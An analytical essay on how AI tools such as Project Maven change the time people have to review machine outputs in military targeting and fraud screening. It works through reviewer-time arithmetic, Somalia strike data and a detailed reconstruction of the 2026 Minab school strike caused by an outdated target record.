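A supplier that promises faster decisions may mean that each finding arrives sooner or that staff receive more findings a day. The difference affects review time, which is the time a person has to check one machine output before someone acts on it. Findings that arrive sooner leave more review time before a deadline, but a larger number of findings leaves less for each one unless the organisation also adds reviewers.

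Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that Maven cut the time to deliver targeting information from 12 hours to under a minute. If a missile launcher will stay in place for 13 hours, an officer who used to have one hour to check the finding and order a strike now has nearly all 13. If nothing else changed, faster software would make careful review easier.

But the number of findings usually changes too. Suppose a headquarters has fifty reviewers who each work a twelve-hour shift. They have 36,000 minutes a day in total, which is 36 minutes per finding for 1,000 findings but only about 7 minutes for 5,000. Cutting staff also reduces the time for each finding. According to Republic World, 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises did work that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war. The table shows the review time for fifty reviewers and for twenty.

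| Findings a day | 50 reviewers | 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 hours | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 1,000 | 36 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |

A headquarters can spend less time on easy findings and more on hard ones. If fifty reviewers work 12 hours each and spend 2 minutes on each of 4,000 easy findings, they have 28 minutes for each of the other 1,000. This works only if they can tell which findings are easy, and an out-of-date entry looks easy when it has a clear picture and a high-confidence label.

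Undetected errors can also grow faster than the number of findings. Suppose 5 percent of findings are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of those when they have 36 minutes per finding but only 40 percent when they have 7. These rates are invented, and experiments with time limits give a better idea of the real effect. With 1,000 findings a day, reviewers miss 10 errors. With 5,000, they miss 150, so five times as many findings produce fifteen times as many undetected errors. To keep reviews at 36 minutes, the headquarters would need 250 reviewers or would have to leave 4,000 findings a day unused.

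### Capacity and strikes in the war with Iran

The best-known claim about Maven's volume is that its capacity rose from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day when it gained language models. The published versions all come from Katrina Manson's reporting, but they differ on what the system does with 5,000 targets. GZERO Media (2026) says Maven could "process" that many. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, which follows a WIRED excerpt from her book, attributes the numbers to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and adds that American forces used to hit fewer than 100 targets a day. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, mentions one NGA official and describes the United States as able to "identify and hit" 5,000. Processing a target may mean little more than preparing a file on it, whereas hitting one requires a weapon and someone's approval.

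Figures for targets struck come mainly from the US government. CSIS puts the number at more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. In *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, Terrill (2026) reports that defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. However, NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* says that reaching 2,000 took six days. The 900 in NDTV's title refers to joint American and Israeli strikes, so it isn't comparable with the other numbers.

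The White House gave the count covering the longest period, saying on 8 April that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The administration described every one of them as a legitimate military target. Klare notes, however, that journalists, including some at the *New York Times*, reported that civilian facilities had been destroyed too.

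Targets averaged about 340 a day over the 38 days, or 7 percent of Maven's claimed capacity. The software's capacity therefore probably didn't limit the campaign; the supply of aircraft and munitions is a more likely limit. At 340 a day, our fifty reviewers would have had about 105 minutes for each target. But they would also have had to check the candidates that nobody struck, and if they examined ten for every one that commanders approved, that would have left about 10 minutes for each. The numbers of reviewers and rejected candidates are not public, so nobody outside the military can work out the real review time.

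CSIS calls the first day's strikes a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven, which implies an old limit of about 100 targets a day. Yet *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, an article on Manson's book, describes the first day as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. American forces could therefore strike some 500 targets in a day fourteen years before Project Maven began. Both claims can be true if staff before Maven could find and prepare only about 100 new targets a day, and the 2003 planners worked from a list they had built over a longer period.

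Many of the first day's targets in Iran may also have come from a list made before the war. If so, dividing one day's staff time by 1,000 would understate how long people had spent on each target, although the planning before the Minab strike was reportedly shortened.

### The case for speed

Some targets stay in one place only briefly. A launcher crew may park, fire and leave within half an hour, so a commander who waits 12 hours for a finding learns only where the launcher was. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools let leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Klare reports that US officials also see an advantage in choosing new targets too quickly for Iran to rebuild what it had lost.

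Fast analysis also covers material that nobody would otherwise read. According to Terrill, officials told Military Times that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. More than 100,000 people use the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If they divided the pages equally, each would have about 60 to read a day, which would take two hours at two minutes a page, and they would still have to compare notes. Most of those pages would go unread without the software, so the fair comparison for a quick machine reading is often no reading at all.

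Warning of an attack depends on this kind of coverage. Defense One reported that in 2025 NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, asked whether analysts had established a baseline everywhere, so that they could warn of anomalies and prevent surprise. An analyst has to know what normal traffic on a road looks like to see that a column of trucks is unusual, and no staff could watch every road long enough to find out.

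Supporters also expect the software to leave people more time for judgement. Drew Cukor estimated that staff once spent 97 percent of their time assembling data, which would leave about 22 minutes for analysis in a twelve-hour shift. If software did half of the assembling, analysts would have more than six hours. That would be a large gain even if the software did not improve the quality of the analysis.

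Some supporters say rapid automated analysis improves quality. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists, among the objectives Maven has helped to achieve, models that meet or exceed human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. But the old test figures were lower for Maven (60 percent) than for analysts (84 percent).

### Stopping payments before the money is gone

A government agency's deadline for checking a payment is the moment it pays. Auditors call paying first and recovering the money later "pay and chase". *Fraud and Improper Payments*, Thomas's (2026) written testimony to a House subcommittee on 13 January, gives the Government Accountability Office's estimate that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. The estimate uses data from 2018 to 2022. Agencies' estimates of improper payments, a separate category that includes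 honest mistakes and payments without enough paperwork, have totalled about $2.8 trillion since 2003.

The savings Thomas reported are much smaller than the estimated fraud. In December 2023, the Treasury's Do Not Pay system gained temporary access to the Social Security Administration's full death records. The Treasury put the net benefit at $109 million in the first year and projected at least $330 million over three years. The first-year figure is about one two-thousandth of the lower estimate of annual fraud, although payments to dead people are only one kind of fraud. Thomas urged Congress to make the data sharing permanent because the requirement to share the records expires in December 2026.

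The largest result Thomas reported from a single search was $4.7 billion in pandemic loans that went to ineligible recipients or that borrowers used for unauthorised purposes. The Small Business Administration found them by screening every loan that one programme made before September 2020. Its tool applied fixed rules, and Thomas specified that it was "not using AI". The agency had already paid out the money, and identifying a bad loan does not guarantee that the agency will recover it. This result is good evidence for checking records systematically, but weak evidence for AI or for the value of stopping payments early.

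Record matching can also be fast without settling a case. In a preliminary analysis, the Accountability Office compared death records with the list of people who had received a health insurance tax credit in 2023. It found more than 58,000 matches, about 0.4 percent of recipients. In 7,000 of these cases, the reported date of death came before enrollment, which suggests fraud or a false match. Many of the others may have enrolled while alive and died later, so an investigator would have to compare dates before accusing anyone.

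Thomas's warning about flawed data also applies to training data. A model trained on wrongly labelled past cases can repeat the mistakes, and somebody may deliberately corrupt the data. He wants staff who know how to use AI and a person who reviews the output and makes the final decision, but he warns that the government has long lacked some of the technical skills it needs.

He also warned that false positives can delay or deny payments to rightful recipients, and that if there are too many, agencies could spend more time finding the AI's mistakes than it saves them. Suppose a caseworker needs 36 minutes to check each flag from the fraud test in the base-rate example. Finding each fraud takes about 40 minutes of checking when 91 percent of flags are correct, but almost seven hours when only 9 percent are, even though the software produces flags just as quickly.

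In November 2020, the Small Business Administration and a contractor introduced a machine-learning tool that rated applications for loan forgiveness by fraud risk. They could then clear flagged loans in batches if the tool rated them low-risk. This leaves more time to review the remaining loans, but reviewers may never individually check a fraudulent loan that gets a low score.

### Why volume may absorb the time saved

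Critics mostly accept that the software saves time, but they doubt that reviewers will get to spend that time on checking. If preparing a target file takes 30 minutes and checking it takes another 30, fifty people on twelve-hour shifts can handle 600 targets a day. If software does all the preparation and the headquarters still wants 600 targets, the same people can spend an hour checking each one. If it wants 1,200, they have 30 minutes per target, the same as before. Above 1,200, they have less time to check each target than they had without the software, and at 5,000 they have about 7 minutes.

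The disagreement is therefore partly about how many targets headquarters will ask for. It will probably ask for more, because a commander has less reason to turn down an additional target when it takes little staff time. Klare adds that after an attack the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, so commanders keep getting new candidates. NDTV describes a goal of identifying 1,000 objects as friend or foe in an hour, which would give each of our fifty reviewers 3 minutes per object.

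Manson told GZERO Media that the process was moving so fast that people were losing the ability to verify its results. She described an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, told a newspaper that approval could become "a mere formality", according to Klare. Neither the targeter's experience nor Amaral's warning shows how often this happens.

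The Iranian figures are some evidence that headquarters do not always use all the capacity available, because American forces would otherwise have struck many more than 340 targets a day. But reviewers must also check candidate targets that are never struck, and the number of candidates could have grown much faster than the number of strikes.

Dan Summers argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026) that Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed, and that governments should agree now on which judgements humans must still make. He points out that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still turn a local community against the troops or divide a coalition, and no fixed rule settles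 whether it is worth that risk. Software that prepares target files faster does little to shorten the discussion of whether to strike, so if the number of files rises anyway, staff are likely to cut that discussion short.

### What happened when Maven reached Somalia

Maven went into use in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026, uses Airwars' records to compare alleged American strikes before and after Maven's introduction. The figures in the table come from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which is the number of deaths divided by the number of strikes.

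| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By this estimate, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes and about 19 to the higher toll per strike.

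The statistical evidence for a change per strike is also weak. The shares in the table correspond to roughly 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and 32 out of 153. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four.

Other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The government loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and contractors took on a larger role. Each of these changes could have increased the number of strikes or the harm from each one. Some strikes in the period before Maven probably took place under the new rules, which further weakens the comparison.

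The number of strikes in Somalia has generally followed the president's policy. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 under Biden and at least 190 so far in Trump's second term. Strikes fell sharply under Biden, who took office three years after Maven reached Somalia, so Maven did not by itself keep the number high.

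There is also evidence that policy affects the harm. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation that examined 884 air operations and linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and the amount of civilian harm commanders could accept. The investigation also used Airwars' data, so any mistakes in those records would affect both studies.

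The US military disputes such records. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 that the military has confirmed or that Airwars rates as fairly well supported. The military admits 5. The minimums in the November comparison add up to 104 in just four years, which is more than 91, so they probably include weaker reports or cases that Airwars added later. In 2017 Stephen Townsend, then commander of the coalition in Iraq and Syria and later head of US Africa Command, wrote that Airwars' assertions were "often unsupported by fact", according to Somaliland Current's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*.

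Even perfect casualty records wouldn't be enough to separate Maven's effect from that of the new, looser rules. Suppose the rules alone would have doubled deaths per strike, from 0.39 to 0.78, and Maven then reduced that figure by a third, to 0.52. Deaths per strike would also have been 0.52 if the rules had made no difference and Maven had raised the figure by a third from 0.39.

Shabibi is right that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but that is a modest conclusion because this design could easily miss a real reduction. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians" in war, but the Somali data don't support that claim either. The data fit the argument that the time saved goes to handling more targets, since strikes rose as expected with a system meant to find them, but strikes would probably have risen under the new rules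 anyway.

A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Airwars reports that no American official publicly said Maven had supported particular strikes until 2024, when one spoke about attacks in Iraq and Syria. Central Command later said it "did not know" about the use of AI in those attacks, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

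Shabibi also describes a strike in which timing mattered. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The strike killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

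If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as a threat. The commander had troops 300 metres away and probably felt he had very little time to find out whether it was one.

### When waiting pays

Whether to wait depends on how much a delay would reduce the chance of a mistake, and on what the mistake and the delay would each cost. Waiting pays when

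(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *C* > *D*

where *p*₁ is the probability of an error if someone acts now, *p*₂ is the probability after the delay, *C* is the cost of the error and *D* is the cost of the delay. Waiting does nothing for *p*₂ unless someone uses the time to gather or check information that could change the decision. Ten more analysts looking at the same outdated database entry would add to *D* and leave the probability of error where it was.

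A warship with a crew of 100 detects something approaching fast. It is probably a missile, but there is a 2 percent chance that it is an airliner with 200 people on board. Waiting another minute would cut the chance of shooting down an airliner to 1 percent, saving 2 lives on average (0.01 × 200). But waiting would also make a missile 30 percentage points more likely to get through and kill the crew, losing about 29 lives on average (0.98 × 0.30 × 100), so the ship should fire now.

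Near a busy air route, waiting can become the better choice. If the chance that the target is an airliner is 20 percent and a minute's wait would cut it to 5 percent, waiting would save 30 lives and lose 24 on average. Summers notes that automated air defences can complete an engagement without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people set in advance. Setting those limits is also a form of review, and people can do it when no missile is approaching.

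Suppose the target is a building believed to store weapons, but there is a 5 percent chance that it is now in civilian use with 100 people inside. If a day's checking would reduce that chance to 1 percent, waiting saves 4 lives on average. If the delay also carries a 1 percent chance that someone moves the weapons and uses them to kill 20 people, it leads to 0.2 deaths on average, so waiting is clearly better. The political damage that Summers describes would add to the harm from an error and strengthen the case for checking.

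Supporters of speed can rightly reply that delay does much more harm when a commander inside a building may leave tonight, or when a pause would let the enemy disperse its forces across the country. But the building has usually been there for years, so staff can check its current use before a war starts, when delay does very little harm. Fifty reviewers could spend 36 minutes on each of 1,000 buildings in a single day.

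An agency's software flags a $1,000 benefit claim as possible fraud, and 9 percent of such flags are correct. The agency could pay now, or hold the payment for two weeks while an investigator checks the claim. If an investigation catches nine frauds in ten, holding the payment saves $81 on average (0.09 × 0.9 × $1,000). If two weeks without the money costs an honest claimant $100 in late fees and borrowing, and the investigation costs $30, the delay costs $121 on average (0.91 × $100 + $30). The agency should pay now and investigate afterwards, particularly if the claimant is a family with no savings, for whom the delay could cost far more than $100.

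If 91 percent of flags are correct, holding the payment saves $819 and costs $39, so the agency should hold it. Neither calculation supports refusing the claim automatically. If only 9 percent of flags are correct, automatic refusal would turn away about ten honest people for every fraudster. If the flagged person already receives the benefit, the agency can keep paying during the investigation and risk only a few more payments.

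## Errors already in the data: the strike on the school in Minab

A data error is a record that was wrong or out of date before the analysis began. An analysis error is a false finding that the software draws from its data. If a benefits office stops Maria Keller's payments because an old employer never reported that she had left, it has acted on a data error. If it stops them because its software merged her file with another Maria Keller's, it has acted on an analysis error. To tell the two apart, it helps to imagine a perfect analyst working from the same records, who would keep the two women's files separate but would still think that Maria had a job.

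Better software does not catch errors in the data unless it also checks the records against another source. Accurate records also go out of date. Suppose 1 percent of the buildings on a list of military sites are converted to civilian use each year, and nobody updates the list. After ten years, nearly 10 percent of the entries are wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096), so software that reads the list flawlessly will include about 96 civilian buildings in every 1,000 it recommends. If testers score the software against the same list, they will count all 96 as correct.

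On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military's target database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and had apparently not published its report by early December. Most evidence about what happened inside the military comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and CNN. The building itself is much better documented because commercial satellites photographed it.

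### The site's change of use

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the school stood on the same block as buildings of the IRGC's navy and that its site originally belonged to the base. The military classification was therefore probably once correct. According to the news site SAN, satellite images show the school and the base as a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance.

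The fullest account of the strike is Bloomberg's investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It dates the completion of the walls and entrances to 2017 and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The dates are compatible if builders put up the fence first and finished the rest a year later. These details are the most reliable part of the story because anyone can buy the images and check them.

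An analyst could also have found the school without satellite images. Air Force Times cites a Reuters investigation that found the school had its own website and was active on social media. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that Reuters also found it in Iranian business listings.

### The note from 2019

Bloomberg reported in June, citing unnamed officials, that an American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them in a system not connected to the main target database. Many later accounts repeat the claim, including a letter to the defense secretary that Senator Kaine's office published, but the letter cites public reporting and so adds no independent confirmation. According to Aydogan (2026), a CNN source said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes and that the finding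 never reached the main database. This source could be a second witness or one of the officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

The wording of the note isn't public. A note reading "new wall on the north side" would have been much easier to ignore than one reading "this is now a school".

The note also makes the error harder to classify. The entry in the target database was wrong before any analysis began, so judged by that database alone, Minab was a data error. But others in the US government had the right information, or at least a good clue to it, and it never reached the people choosing targets. Maven also displays satellite imagery. If it had a recent image of the playground when it recommended the site, a perfect analyst using everything in Maven would have rejected the target, and part of the failure would count as an analysis error. Nobody has said publicly which images of Minab were in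 Maven that day.

### MIDB and MARS

The relevant database was the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees it and is also responsible for its intended replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which uses AI and is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. The Government Accountability Office reportedly pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. These details all come from a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

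When an analyst sees that a building has changed, someone still has to correct its entry in a database like MIDB. If the analyst records the change in a different tool and nobody corrects the entry, the wrong classification can remain for years alongside the right observation. Outdated target data was already a familiar problem. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the American data were 10 or 20 years old.

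Finishing MARS on time might not have saved the school. CNN's sources said that the old intelligence came from both databases, and moving an entry to a new system preserves any mistake in it.

The Decoder reports that people reviewed the Minab building several times but never updated the entry, and the letter from Senator Kaine's office describes the school as repeatedly revalidated. Repeated reviews add little evidence if every reviewer reads the same entry. The public accounts don't describe what the reviewers looked at.

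Outdated imagery seems to have been only part of the problem. According to The Decoder, the New York Times found that the imagery the military used was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, two years after the walls went up and a year after the image with the soccer pitch, so it should have shown a walled-off site with its own entrance. Albergotti plausibly suggests that nobody reacted because a reviewer who already believed the compound was military had little reason to doubt it without an older image for comparison. CNN's sources said the data on the base next door was more than ten years old, but they may have meant the written entry rather than the imagery.

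### From the target list to the launch

Officials told Bloomberg that in late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Analysts were still updating old records when the strikes began. They had reportedly started with mobile targets and the more threatening sites, leaving fixed locations like the one in Minab largely unverified. This order makes sense for keeping track of where targets are, since launchers move, but it works badly for buildings whose occupants have changed.

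The Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts for records that needed to be verified again. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes despite these warnings. SAN reports that two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Aydogan quotes one source as saying, "It was obviously old info." As described, the alerts concerned the age of the records and did not identify any building as a school.

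Staff then fed the Minab site, still classified as an IRGC facility, into Maven along with other potential targets. People involved in the investigation said the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. They also said Maven did in several minutes much of the list preparation that had taken staff hours in earlier wars. Some people at Central Command expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why, according to the Los Angeles Times.

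The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly stresses that none of this establishes that an AI system decided to attack a school. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Defense One and Forecast International describe a less central role for it. No published evidence connects Claude with the Minab entry.

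Officials involved in the investigation said that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams looked at the site before the strike. These teams map the civilians around a target, estimate how many people are present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration had built them up after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. Their review was never mandatory but had become routine.

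Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut most of the staff. ProPublica, which SAN cites, reported a cut of about 90 percent from around 200 people. Bloomberg's sources described a similar cut, to fewer than 20 people. According to both reports, Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although ProPublica reported that the command later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign.

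Two other checks may or may not have taken place. Former military leaders told Albergotti that human reviewers normally look over planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for computer-vision software to compare images if something seems odd. The second check, an optional procedure called target vetting, tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it used target vetting.

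Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the two-storey school and its grounds while classes were in session. The journalist Jeremy Scahill said in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) that a preschool teacher next door led her five- and six-year-olds out to the road and told them not to look back.

Counts of the dead differ:

| Source of the count | People killed | Children among them |
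|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor in Minab, early April | 156 | 120 students |
| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

The prosecutor's count, the most detailed, is reported in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). It lists 156 dead: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a teacher. Amnesty International and Scahill's outlet, Drop Site News, also give 156 dead, including 120 children, though they may have relied partly on the same list. The state media total includes 168 children and 14 teachers. Several early Western reports gave totals between 170 and 175.

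### What the US government has acknowledged

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at one point said, without evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike, although Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that it was American. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. NPR later confirmed a preliminary finding of US responsibility. Admiral Cooper of Central Command came closest to acknowledging this publicly when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The White House has said that the investigation continues and that the United States does not target civilians. Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think anybody would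 ever be able to say what had happened.

United Nations investigators reached a much harsher view in September. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that they concluded the Minab strike and another American strike on the same day may have been war crimes, and also found that Iran may have committed crimes. They said the failure to verify the target in Minab "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment.

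The military's findings have been slow to appear. CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. A separate inquiry began in March, and its investigators have interviewed service members involved. Officials described that inquiry as nearly complete for several months, yet in October Hegseth's advisers told colleagues they planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, sources said in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing. A House defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to send the report to the Armed Services Committee, but this deadline would have little effect as long as the Pentagon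 can say the inquiry is unfinished.

The delay limits what anyone can conclude about causes. Officials who describe an unpublished report choose which findings to mention, and they may have reasons to blame the software, the commanders or the staff cuts.

### Would a correct record have been enough?

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed human analysts for missing changes in the images and for either overlooking public information about the school or failing to add it to the database. They are almost certainly right about the importance of the record. Military experts told him that planners would have removed the site from the list had anyone identified it as a school. Correcting the entry in 2019 is the single change most likely to have prevented the strike. The children might still have been in danger, since the base next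 door would have remained a target.

Connecting the analyst's tool to MIDB would have been a weaker remedy, because it would only have carried the note to the target entry. Someone would still have had to read the note, look into it and change the classification, and commanders might have set it aside, as they reportedly did with other warnings.

Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare far more images than people can and a simple internet search might have turned up the school. This is a good argument about the technology, since image comparison probably would have detected a new wall and entrance. But many real bases also put up walls, so the comparison would have flagged many sites that were still military. Suppose it flagged 200 of 1,000 targets. At 36 minutes each, checking them all would take 120 hours, or one twelve-hour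 day for ten reviewers. That is a small effort for an opening assault, but a commander would have had to order the comparison and wait for the reviewers.

Albergotti's statement in March that the early suspicion of AI "turned out to be wrong" now looks too strong. It came six months before Bloomberg's account of excessive reliance on Maven. An AI-enabled system recommended the site, and the AI that could have caught the error was apparently not used for that purpose. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes AI's role better, arguing that it did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. A headquarters that can strike more targets in a day will also act on more wrong entries in its data.

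### Did staff expect too much of Maven?

The officials who described the investigation said that some personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of what goes into Maven, but that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

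Both sides can be right, because Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it while officers wrongly believed that it was checking the records. An officer who saw no warning beside the Minab entry could have concluded that Maven had examined the record and found nothing wrong. Palantir's answer addresses who was responsible for the data, but not whether a system that ranks targets should prominently show how old each record is. Palantir also has a commercial interest in keeping the discussion on the data.

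If staff had understood that Maven didn't check its sources, the strike would probably have been only slightly less likely. They would still have needed time to check the records themselves, and the order for a massive first day had taken away much of that time. If Maven had checked its sources, as staff imagined it did, the strike would have been considerably less likely. Palantir built such a feature within months of the strike, so the obstacle was probably not technical.

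This explanation does not fit easily with CNN's report that the targeting systems did carry warnings about old records. If alerts were already there, it is unclear why staff would have relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence. One possibility is that the alerts appeared in the target-development platform but did not transfer with the record to Maven, so people using Maven later in the process never saw them. Another is that junior staff trusted Maven while senior commanders knew about the alerts and overruled them. The two possibilities call for different fixes, and only the full report or the system's logs could show which is true.

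### Would heeding the warnings have been enough?

If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew they were acting on old records, so the strike was more a decision to accept a risk than a failure of knowledge. If they had insisted on a fresh check of every flagged target, someone would probably have looked at a current image of Minab and would have had a good chance of noticing the playground. But that person could well have missed it, since earlier reviews had passed the building.

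Commanders could have struck the flagged targets that had recent imagery and held the other flagged buildings for a day or two while analysts looked at them. Their case for going ahead is that the first strikes had to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy can threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. If much of the intelligence for the opening targets was over ten years old, as CNN reported, holding back every flagged target could have left too few for the plan to work. Even a selective delay might have let some enemy boats or weapons leave, but delaying the strike on the school would have had no military downside, because there was nothing military in it.

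Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. Commanders may have skipped the checks partly because too few trained people were available to do them.

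### Would the civilian-harm team have caught it?

Critics of Hegseth focus mainly on the cuts. According to DeCamp, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution in September to impeach Hegseth that tied the strike to the dismantling of civilian protection. The argument is reasonable. A team assigned to map civilians near a target would be more likely to consult a street map or a school's website than a team checking whether a site is on the list. The mapping team's review would also have been at least partly independent of MIDB, which the earlier revalidations apparently were not.

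Restoring the staff alone would not have been enough. Central Command had also decided to leave the team out of planning and operations, so ten people might have missed Minab because nobody showed it to them. Ten reviewers given 1,000 targets the day before the attack would have had about 7 minutes for each in a twelve-hour shift. With five days, they would have had 36 minutes for each, which is plenty of time to find a school that had its own website. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether the team's usual checks would have raised questions about the site. A full team probably would have caught the error with a week's notice, but might well have missed it if brought in on the last night.

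### Changes since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more public information showing where civilians are and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Officials say Maven still doesn't select or remove targets by itself.

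An automated re-check of this sort could search for information that contradicts each entry, such as a newer image or a listing on a public map. Targeting experts have proposed checking entries against services like Google Maps and having people review any mismatch. This would very likely have worked for Minab, since the school was easy to find online. It would be less useful for protecting a clinic that opened last month or civilians sheltering in an abandoned barracks, because neither may appear on any map. An enemy could also mislead the check by listing a real missile store as a school.

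The only public result is a remark from one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who told Bloomberg that the new features had already caught some anomalies. There are no public figures for how many anomalies they caught, how many of those were civilian sites, how many valid targets the software flagged by mistake, or how many stale entries it missed. The Straits Times mentions a series of civilian-casualty incidents in the months after Minab, but without knowing their causes, one can't count them as evidence for or against the new checks. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that Palantir had made civilian protection part of its public message by November. The company had published no measurements to support that message.

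Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If the new software detects that a barracks has become a school, an analyst can keep it off that day's list, but the entry in MIDB stays wrong until someone changes it by hand. A planner who later uses the database through a different tool could still find the school listed as a barracks.

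## False findings written by language models

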